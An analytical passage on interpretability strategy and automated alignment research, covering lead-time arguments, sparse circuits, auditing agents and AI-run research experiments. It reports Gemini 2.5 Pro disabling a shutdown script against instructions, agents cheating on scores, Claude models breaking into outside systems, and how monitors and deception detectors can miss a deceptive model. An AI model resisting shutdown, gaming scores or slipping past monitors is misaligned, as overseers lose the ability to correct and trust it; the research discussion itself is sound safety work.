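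The team's impression is that networks contain some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and many minor, messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the legible part and made little progress on the rest. The team is willing to work with that incomplete picture, which is a reasonable bet if dangerous tendencies show up in the legible part, but nobody has established that they do.

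Meanwhile, the models had become more useful to study, showing behaviour that earlier ones had not. Nanda said in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the day after the announcement, that the work on evaluation awareness had become possible only very recently.

### When waiting is safe

For problems where even the best proxy tasks are very limited, Google DeepMind thinks it is usually best to "wait and study these in future, when model capabilities advance enough". Its example, given in a footnote, is detecting deception in a model that reasons in activations instead of words. The team considers this extremely important, but is too unsure what such models will look like to study it productively.

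Nine months after the team gave that example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Forkast attributed its less readable reasoning to recurrent depth, which lets a model do more of its reasoning in activations. This may not be the design the team had in mind, but it raises much the same problem. Outside researchers cannot inspect Astra's internals, and anyone who waits for a danger to appear may see it first in another company's product.

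Researchers can sometimes imitate a future problem instead. For example, people may be unable to judge a superhuman AI's outputs. In another footnote, the team suggests recreating this difficulty with a present model by setting a rule that researchers can't look at its outputs themselves and can only show them to a weaker model.

The downside of waiting depends on how much time passes between the first realistic example of a danger and the danger itself, and on how much of the work needs that example. When researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, only the last step needed such an example, and that step was quick.

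Suppose, to use invented dates, that the general work takes two years and the specific work six months. A good example appears in January 2029, and the danger arrives in January 2030. A team that starts only when the example appears will finish in mid-2031, eighteen months too late, while a team that has already done the general work will finish in mid-2029, with six months to spare. It therefore makes sense to wait for an example before starting the specific work, but only if somebody has done the general work in the meantime.

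### How DeepMind's team works now

The team starts from a North Star, its term for a stepping-stone goal that would help AGI go well. It then looks for a proxy task on today's models. If the goal is to find hidden aims, for example, the proxy could be an auditing game. The team considers a proxy good if success at it would change the researchers' minds about how close they are to the goal.

The Google DeepMind team thinks its SAE research failed this test because they measured progress by reconstruction and sparsity. They feel they learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*.

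An investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the new approach. The researchers gave the model maths problems and warned that the machine would shut down before the model had finished them. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even when the researchers had explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They did not examine its activations, because reading its chain of thought and changing the prompt had answered the question.

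The answer may not hold for other models. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. DeepMind's team could not investigate those models because they are closed. The approach also relies on models writing down their reasoning, which became less dependable in 2026.

In another project that the team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang worked on a problem that may become more serious later. Training data sometimes contains a misleading cue that developers can't realistically remove. For instance, a highly capable model might detect signs that it is in training and learn to depend on them. They took data in which every example contained a misleading cue and, without changing the data, tried to stop a model from learning the cue. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by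 removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations.

That is early work on a future danger. Unlike the SAE research, it had a test the researchers could use to see which of their ideas had failed.

### Curiosity and the two-week limit

The team leaves some room for curiosity, but it aims to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working, and to drop it if it shows no promise. In an appendix, it considers the objection that a few undirected basic science projects produce most of the important insights, and that short time limits would end those projects. The team thinks this might be true. Its members disagree about how much weight the objection deserves, but they agree that some fraction of the field should do undirected basic science.

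They still advise the next researcher to be more pragmatic, because many researchers find curiosity-driven research the most appealing kind and the field probably does too much of it. They describe the limit as a point for deciding whether to continue, and would extend it for research that takes longer to produce results, such as designing new kinds of network.

Their main example of success, the audit of Sonnet 4.5, came from a less orderly process. It began when Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. According to Google DeepMind, the five-person group uses objective tasks to check its findings at the end, but is wary of focusing on them during the research. In another project, the group asked what a model's "Assistant" character consists of. It spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before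 finding a direction that seemed to represent the character. A strict two-week limit could have ended that project too soon.

DeepMind's team attributes the group's success to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is still a lot to discover. It doesn't expect most researchers to have these advantages. That is a fair reason for others to set themselves stricter limits, but it also means the best-known success of pragmatic interpretability is weak evidence for planning research around a proxy task.

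### Critics who had been sceptical for longer

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had made a broader attack in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), where he argued that most of the ways people hoped interpretability would reduce risk were weak. He thought that detecting deception with it seemed out of reach and that other methods could often do the same job better. He also worried that it would give people a false sense of control. When he later reviewed the post, he was more optimistic about the technical prospects, largely because of SAEs, but he hadn't changed his view of what the field should prioritise. SAEs then did poorly in DeepMind's tests, so his original scepticism has held up better than his later optimism.

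Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott objected to the goal itself in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that neural networks are complex systems, and that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp may have to leave out most of what matters. For example, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Nobody could keep a thousand one-megabyte books in mind, and even those would add up to only a thousandth of the model's size. They preferred to study larger patterns in a model's activations, as weather forecasters study pressure systems instead of molecules.

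Probes and steering vectors, the simple tools that have worked best so far, fit their advice. But the argument from size applies only to explaining a whole model. Someone checking whether a model is misleading its users may need to understand only a small part of it, if researchers can find that part.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* also says that different teams mapped the same model's features and reported different results. This is a more direct problem for anyone hoping to compile a complete list of a model's concepts, because at most one of two conflicting maps can match the concepts the model uses.

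### The case for understanding networks completely

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to the pragmatic turn on 5 December 2025 in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to tell apart explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as honest cooperation and scheming. He compared this understanding to using a debugger on a program instead of printing a few values and guessing.

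Gao also uses the wrong-phenomena objection to support his own case. Future systems will probably differ from present ones, so he wants knowledge that carries over. People who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working. Someone who has only found that a steering vector suppresses a behaviour in this year's model has little basis for trusting it in next year's. On this view, the less researchers can foresee the danger, the more they should value general understanding over tools for particular tasks.

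His main evidence that such understanding is possible was *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which he and colleagues at OpenAI had published the month before. They trained small transformers in which almost every weight is zero, by repeatedly setting all but the largest weights to zero. This left each neuron with only a few connections to trace. For a particular task, they removed as many parts of the network as they could while it still performed well, holding each removed part at its average activation. The remaining parts formed the circuit for that task.

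One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit first detects the opening mark and records whether it is single or double. A later step copies that type from the opening mark. On tasks like this, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The researchers also used a circuit to predict that a model would fail on long lists, and it did. The model works out how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. One bracket contributes 0.1 to an average over ten tokens but only 0.01 over a hundred, so longer text should dilute the signal. Google DeepMind's list of good proxy tasks includes inputs designed to test an explanation in this way, so ambitious research can meet the company's demand for feedback.

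These methods are far from usable on a frontier model. The OpenAI researchers estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. If an ordinary model costs $100 million to train, the sparse version would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. The researchers also struggled to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and their attempts to explain existing ordinary models were preliminary.

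Anthropic had earlier failed to get interpretable neurons by limiting how many could be active at once. OpenAI limited the connections between neurons instead and made more progress. This is a reason to be patient with an idea that fails in its first form, but it also suggests how long the research takes.

At Anthropic, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) examined a further obstacle in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Even with a perfect list of features, people could not read a network's weights like a computer program, because there are too few dimensions for each feature to have its own. In the earlier example of three concepts stored in a plane, a component that writes the first also changes the reading of the second by −0.5. The network may have no use for this connection, but in the weights it looks like part of the design.

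Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it affects the model's output and whether it helps. If researchers could identify the interference reliably, they might be able to remove it and read the connections that remain. Anthropic's first SAE results, published nearly three years earlier, also came from a one-layer model. Researchers had to find features before they could study the false connections between them, so this part of the work does seem to have the long sequence of steps that the lead-time argument assumes.

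### Whether breakthroughs can have a plan

Richard Ngo, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made a more general objection in the comments on the Google DeepMind post. He expected that choosing research by its likely impact, or by whether it will be useful within ten years, would steer people away from important discoveries. He suggested that it is nearly impossible to predict how the greatest breakthroughs will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the effects of their theories before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within a decade.

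Ngo thought much of AI safety had settled for small improvements and no longer aimed to solve the central problem. He saw pragmatic interpretability as another step in that direction. After Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected, Ngo added that it was considerably more principled than his other examples.

Shah had replied that some people believe small improvements can reduce the risk substantially, and that the vast majority of progress happens that way. Another commenter agreed and doubted that anything would "solve" alignment, but said that a great change in understanding might reduce the risk even more, or might waste a lot of time.

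Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven the progress in AI that created the danger, so researchers who follow their interests without a strategy could do harm. Ngo answered that the early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, and that the field set this goal aside when it turned to deep learning and easily measured results. He admitted that such a story is easy to construct in hindsight.

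Newton and Darwin are also a selective sample, because nobody cites the many people who followed their curiosity for years and found nothing. DeepMind's team had anticipated this problem in its appendix, writing that the difficulty is working out which ideas are the great ones.

Ngo could still be right about the average. Suppose an ordinary project produces one unit of safety, while a curiosity-driven one has a 2 per cent chance of producing 100. The curiosity-driven project then produces two units on average. But if a breakthrough has only a 40 per cent chance of arriving before it is needed, its average drops to 0.8 units and the ordinary project is better. Breakthroughs can be slow; Darwin took about twenty years to go from his first notebooks on evolution to *On the Origin of Species*. Ngo's objection is therefore strongest for people who expect dangerous AI to be decades away.

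Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, has also defended interpretability research against a "wait and see" attitude. But few of the critics recommend waiting in every case. DeepMind's team advises it only where there is no usable proxy task, and generally advises working on something else in the meantime.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's team had mainly worked on a long-term programme to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to study models' cognition at other levels of abstraction, which suggests that it no longer assumes that research should start with the smallest components.

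Lindsey's reasons are more urgent than DeepMind's. He worries that it will become harder to catch problems by reading what models write. He cites OpenAI's results on GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He concludes that white-box monitoring needs to be improved, evaluated and put into use sooner.

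The team had also put considerable effort into investigating the year's cybersecurity incidents, including the one at the UK's AI Security Institute. These investigations often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its situation led to its decision. Lindsey considers both natural questions for interpretability.

The team also wants to predict how training will affect the alignment of later models. It is therefore continuing some basic research on how models think and how they generalise, meaning how they apply what they learned in training to new situations. Generalisation is a sensible subject to keep, because a developer who understood why training on one behaviour changes another could apply that knowledge to future models, whereas a detector built for one present danger may not help with them.

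The degrading text is close to what the lead-time argument predicted, because black-box evidence became less reliable before the white-box tools meant to replace it were dependable. The team's new priorities look like a late attempt to make those tools dependable. The risk is that the same few specialists may keep postponing their research to explain the latest incident, even when that research would take a long time.

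### A shorter horizon, with one real disagreement

The team's planning horizon of six to 18 months from December 2026 runs from June 2027 to June 2028. Anthropic's May 2026 forecast for powerful AI ran to May 2028, so the horizon covers almost all the time the company thought it might have left.

For anyone who accepts that forecast, the lead-time argument itself supports the change. If powerful AI arrives in mid-2028, a method that takes five years to develop should have been started by mid-2023, so starting one now is too late, but a one-year method can still be ready. Anthropic's move therefore shortens its horizon, and Lindsey gives no sign of thinking that the early work was a mistake.

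The forecast may be wrong, though. A five-year project begun in December 2026 would finish in time if powerful AI arrived in 2032 or later. If the chance of that is 30 per cent, the project keeps 30 per cent of the value it would have had with unlimited time. It could still be a good use of some people's effort, especially if few others are doing it.

Google DeepMind disagrees with the argument more deeply. The team would want feedback from present models even with 20 years to spare, so it rejects spending years on a method for a danger that nobody can yet imitate. Its proxy tasks are meant to prepare for future systems, but it has given up hope that researchers can develop the right tool first and find out afterwards whether it works.

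Whether that is wise depends partly on how gradually the danger appears. The team expects that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will be broadly similar to today's language models, which would make present models good proxies. If those systems are very different, feedback from present models could lead researchers very confidently in the wrong direction. The team replies that trying hard to understand the best current models is still a fairly robust strategy, because researchers can adapt as the models change. It concedes that people who expect a sharp break might reasonably prefer more fundamental questions, and suggests subjects such as superposition that have stayed relevant for years and across different kinds of network.

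### If every team made the same move

Pragmatic researchers use tools that others developed without a near deadline, such as the steering vectors and SAE-based circuits that Anthropic used to check its natural language autoencoders. A field that worked only on projects of 6 to 18 months could keep improving and combining such tools for some time, but it would be less likely to produce the next general technique. People might not notice the loss until the existing tools stopped working.

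Abandoning ambitious interpretability would also mean losing the only approach that aims at very high confidence. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, describes the work's purpose as predicting how models will act in untested situations and being able to change their goals safely, and classes it as work on the worst case. Most proxy tasks use models that are not trying to defeat the examiner's tools, so success on these tasks is weak evidence that the tools would work on a model that is. Ambitious interpretability has not solved this problem either, but a complete account of a network would make it harder for a deceptive model to hide anything.

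Google DeepMind wants ambitious research to continue as one bet among several, and its advice is meant for the next researcher choosing a project. But if every team correctly concludes that the field has enough people working on complete understanding, they might all leave at once, and too few would remain. The DeepMind team found it hard to tell whether ambitious research was overcrowded, so it could not say how many people should move.

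The work continued in 2026. Anthropic published the study of interference weights in August, while its priorities were shifting, and the entry on reverse engineering names researchers including Lee Sharkey, David Bau and Atticus Geiger. Much of this research uses small models, so universities and independent groups can do it without access to a frontier system. Companies can then concentrate on audits and incidents that outsiders cannot investigate. This division of labor becomes a problem when a method such as OpenAI's sparse training is ready to try on a large model, because only a few companies could pay for the experiment.

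## Leaving the research to later AI systems

The lead-time argument assumes that the speed of research is fixed. But AI systems may soon do much of the research, and a method that would take people ten years to develop might then take two. If so, it might be better to wait for those systems than to start now and do the same work slowly and at great expense.

### How much a speed-up saves

Suppose a research programme needs six researcher-years of work that must be done in sequence, and after year two, AI systems make the work go three times as fast. The remaining four years of work take 4/3 years, so the programme ends after about 3.3 years instead of 6. A team that did nothing for two years and then handed the whole programme to the AI systems would finish after 4 years (2 + 6/3). The two years of early work would therefore bring the result forward by only eight months.

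However, AI may not speed up some of the work. Some experiments have to run for weeks, and people need time to decide whether they believe a result. If half of the remaining four years of work cannot be sped up, the programme ends in year 4.7 (2 + 2 + 2/3), and the saving falls from 2.7 years to 1.3. Even if AI did the other half instantly, the programme would not end before year 4.

AI may also speed up the work that leads to dangerous systems. Suppose that without automation, these systems would arrive in year 6, just as the interpretability programme finishes. If all the work towards them triples in speed after year 2, they arrive in year 3.3 instead. If only half of the remaining interpretability work speeds up as much and the rest can't be sped up, the tool comes 16 months too late. For the tool to be ready in time, automation therefore has to shorten the lead time by at least as much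 as it shortens the time left before dangerous systems arrive.

### From labels to audits

Researchers began by having AI systems label neurons and features. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 work in which Bills and colleagues used language models to explain neurons. The usual method is to show a model passages that activate a neuron or feature and ask what they have in common. People could hardly do this by hand for the largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, which has 34 million features. At one minute per feature and 2,000 working hours a year, labelling them would take one person about 280 years. But people still decided which experiments to run, and the AI only interpreted the results.

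Anthropic's auditing agents of 2025 could choose their own experiments. One was an investigator that could chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic tested the investigator on the auditing game in which three of four human teams had found a model's hidden objective. It succeeded in 13 per cent of runs under realistic conditions, and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many copies in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. Anthropic had developed the agent on this same game, so these rates may overstate its ability.

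Another agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had described. In 88 per cent of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours held hundreds of conversations at once, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced. Anthropic used auditing agents in its assessments of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they were saving work within months.

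### Research with a score to beat

In 2026, Anthropic gave AI agents research problems with a numerical score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a problem that stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. A weak model acts as teacher to a stronger one, and the score is the share of the gap between them that the student makes up:

score = (student − teacher) / (best possible − teacher)

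The score would be 0.75 if the teacher got 60 per cent of questions right, the student could get at most 80 per cent, and the student ended up with 75 per cent. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which they had not worked on. But it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic tested only one idea, once, with a simple scoring method, but thought the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given. Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it had the student give that answer and ignore the teacher.

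Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents a broader task in August. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and reward hacking, and had agents look for ways to train each one out of a small open model. The procedure for each failure was:

1. Four agents survey the published research.
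2. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposes a training method and writes it up before seeing any result.
3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects methods that use test data or that copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scores it, and the result goes on a leaderboard that all five agents can see.

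The agents then try again. For each failure, three to five benchmarks measure how far a method closes the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. The overall score is the geometric mean, which falls below the ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closes 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43 per cent (the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) rather than 63. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

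The agents made progress on all ten failures and, according to Anthropic, closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. For every failure, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost all cases, they also reduced the misbehaviour in simulated conversations, which nobody had used to choose the methods.

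### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test an idea and improve it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the top score in a large group is usually partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved a score by 3 points, the top scorer would appear about 8 points better than it was. The results on new benchmarks and in conversations show that the improvements were real, but they may have been smaller than the leaderboard scores indicated.

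On deception, the agents' lead over people depends heavily on which human result is used for comparison. In Anthropic's chart, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and people closed 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average over the ideas of six researchers. Anthropic also says the agents' best method performed 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, which implies that one person closed well over half the gap without any trial runs.

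The agents relied heavily on earlier human research. On flattery, 98 per cent of their methods were versions of one published technique, and on jailbreaks they used the finding that a single direction in the activations largely controls refusal. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from the flattery task, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the drop is only suggestive. If later AI systems also rely on published work, abandoning early research would leave them less to build on.

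An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title dropped "reliably" and added "well-characterized", which fits the experiment better because the agents improved models on problems that people had already defined and learned to measure.

### Agents that study a model's internals

The same pattern appears in interpretability, where three groups tested agents in 2026. Haklay and colleagues asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the components of six circuits that researchers had already studied. Its explanations were often close to the published ones. But an agent that designed its own experiments did no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results in a single request.

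The published explanations were also an unreliable standard for scoring agents. Claude could recite one of the circuits from memory, including the position of each part. In another circuit, people had described a component as attending to the previous word, but on a wider set of texts it attended most strongly to that word only 42 per cent of the time. An agent could therefore score well by recalling an explanation instead of doing research, or lose marks for a correct answer that differed from the published one.

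In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by using 84 small transformers based on short programs. Because they had the programs, they knew what all 163 components did. The best agent assigned 79 per cent of components to the right one of five categories, compared with 44 per cent for always choosing the most common category. The best agent at identifying a model's overall task got 83 per cent right. The agents' descriptions of what a component did were weaker, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1.

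The stronger agents usually formed sensible hypotheses but often failed to test them properly. They planned incomplete experiments, wrote code that didn't run, or stopped before they settled the question. This is a serious weakness in safety work, where a plausible but untested explanation can do harm.

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents an SAE with 131,072 features and asked them to find the one that best represented a concept, such as the Portuguese language. A good agent writes texts in Portuguese and compares them with English texts about Portuguese, so that it doesn't pick a feature for the topic instead. The researchers compared the agents' choices with features experts had selected.

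| | Best agent | Expert choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tells texts with the concept from texts without it | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steers the model towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall score | 65.8 | 85.6 |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding a feature that goes along with a concept, but much worse at finding one that changes behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that agents often misread their own measurements. Agents built on generally more capable models tended to do better, so the gap may close without anyone working on it specifically.

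In all three studies, people supplied the circuit or the SAE and decided what counted as a good answer. Soares thought people could do some of the research in parallel, but not the search for the right concepts. Agents can clearly take over some of that parallel work. None of the experiments asked them for a new concept such as superposition, so the studies provide little evidence about whether AI will shorten the search for concepts, which is what makes the lead time long.

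### Trusting the automated researcher

If people need interpretability tools to find out whether an AI system is deceptive, they can't simply ask that system to build them. It could produce a detector that works on every known example of deception but misses the system's own deception.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the plan could fail even if no system is trying to sabotage it. They focus on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what an experiment on a planted trait implies about an ordinary model. An AI trained on human approval learns to avoid the mistakes its reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are ones they miss. It may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test for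 scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a deceptive model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million (0.3¹⁰). But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and all ten miss the model when it is false, the chance is at least 5 per cent. People reading the ten reports might not notice the shared assumption. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose the error, but here someone might release a dangerous system before that happens.

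Bowkis and colleagues think capability research suffers less from this problem because its goals are generally easy to measure. Chen and colleagues likewise worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because testing each one took only half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only after a model has been working on its own for days. An agent could complete 144 half-hour trials in the time it takes to run one three-day trial. The threefold speed-up in the earlier example would have almost no effect on such long trials.

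People also have to know what to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, their agents have no score to improve. After Claude models broke into outside systems, Anthropic added to its pre-release tests a hacking exercise that has no legitimate solution. An automated researcher could have worked on that problem earlier, but only if someone had thought of the test.

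A poor measure may do more damage when research is fast. Agents told in 2023 to improve the reconstruction and sparsity of SAEs would probably have produced much better scores within weeks, but the SAEs might still have performed worse than a linear probe.

### Weaker researchers and independent checks

The usual answer to the trust problem is to have a weaker system, which people understand better, do the research on its stronger successor. In an early test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to correct all ten failures in an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best solution, which needed only about 2,400 training examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8.

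This is encouraging, but the two models scored only two points apart on a general capability index, at 156 and 158. The unfinished model had already had some alignment training, and the researchers measured success with the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet was trying to improve on. A plan that relies on small steps also needs many of them. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of correctly establishing that the next is safe, the chance that ten in a row succeed is about 60 per cent.

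Independent checks can catch some mistakes and cheating. In the main August study, the operating system blocked the agents from accessing the hidden tests, and no agent could change its description of a method after seeing the result. A monitor later found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of the cheating agents had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by luck, and none of the 39 attempts became a reported result.

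However, the monitor was the same model as the researchers, so it might share their blind spots. It also read their chains of thought, which have become less informative in some newer models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A monitor from another company and some human inspection would give more independent evidence, though neither would catch an error that everyone makes.

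One advantage of interpretability is that people can check a detector without trusting the AI system that built it, by testing it on models with known, planted traits. They can run it on new cases, measure its false alarms and keep the answers from the system that built it. A safety assessment of a whole model is much harder to check this way. But passing such tests shows only that a detector finds traits like the planted ones, which have so far been a poor guide to natural behaviour.

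In 2025, Nanda took a more cautious position than either side. He did not feel able to predict what thousands of AI systems doing the research might achieve, and he wanted to hedge because they might well exist before superintelligence. He also guessed that using them to oversee other AIs should take priority over using them for interpretability. The 2026 experiments have not settled the question, because they involved far fewer agents and much narrower problems.

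### What to do before then

The reply makes some early work less urgent. People have little reason to spend years labelling features, adjusting probes or making small gains on an established benchmark, because agents already do much of this cheaply. Chen and colleagues put an agent's running cost at about $4 an hour, while they paid their human researchers $150. Training out a well-understood failure is also becoming something agents can do cheaply.

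Work that AI can't speed up becomes more urgent. Take another six-year programme, and suppose its tasks can be done in any order. AI arrives after year two and makes three years' worth of the work go three times as fast, but can't speed up the other three. The programme takes 4 years if people spend the first two on work that AI can't speed up, and 5.3 years if they spend them on work that it can.

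Much of the work to do first is finding ways to recognise a correct result. Automated researchers will need several benchmarks for each danger, including dangers that have none yet, because Chen and colleagues found that improving a model on a single benchmark did not carry over to others. Automated researchers will also need more models with known answers, planted in enough different ways that a tool can't pass by detecting the planting method. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research that is too recent for a model to have learned about. This would reduce the problem of memorised answers, and people could help by keeping full records of their projects now, including the failures.

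Someone also has to judge the results, and there are far more of them than people can read. Khan and colleagues used two AI judges and kept the lower score, after checking that the judges largely agreed with people on a sample of 68 explanations. Judges for harder questions will need similar checks, which people can do only while they can still work out the right answers themselves. Bowkis and colleagues propose practising on tasks that an expert can assess but a non-expert can't, to see which methods help the non-expert reach the correct verdict.

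A benchmark written in 2026 for detecting deception in later AI systems may still measure the wrong thing, just as a detector built in 2026 may look for the wrong thing. Fast automated research would then produce many methods that pass the wrong test.
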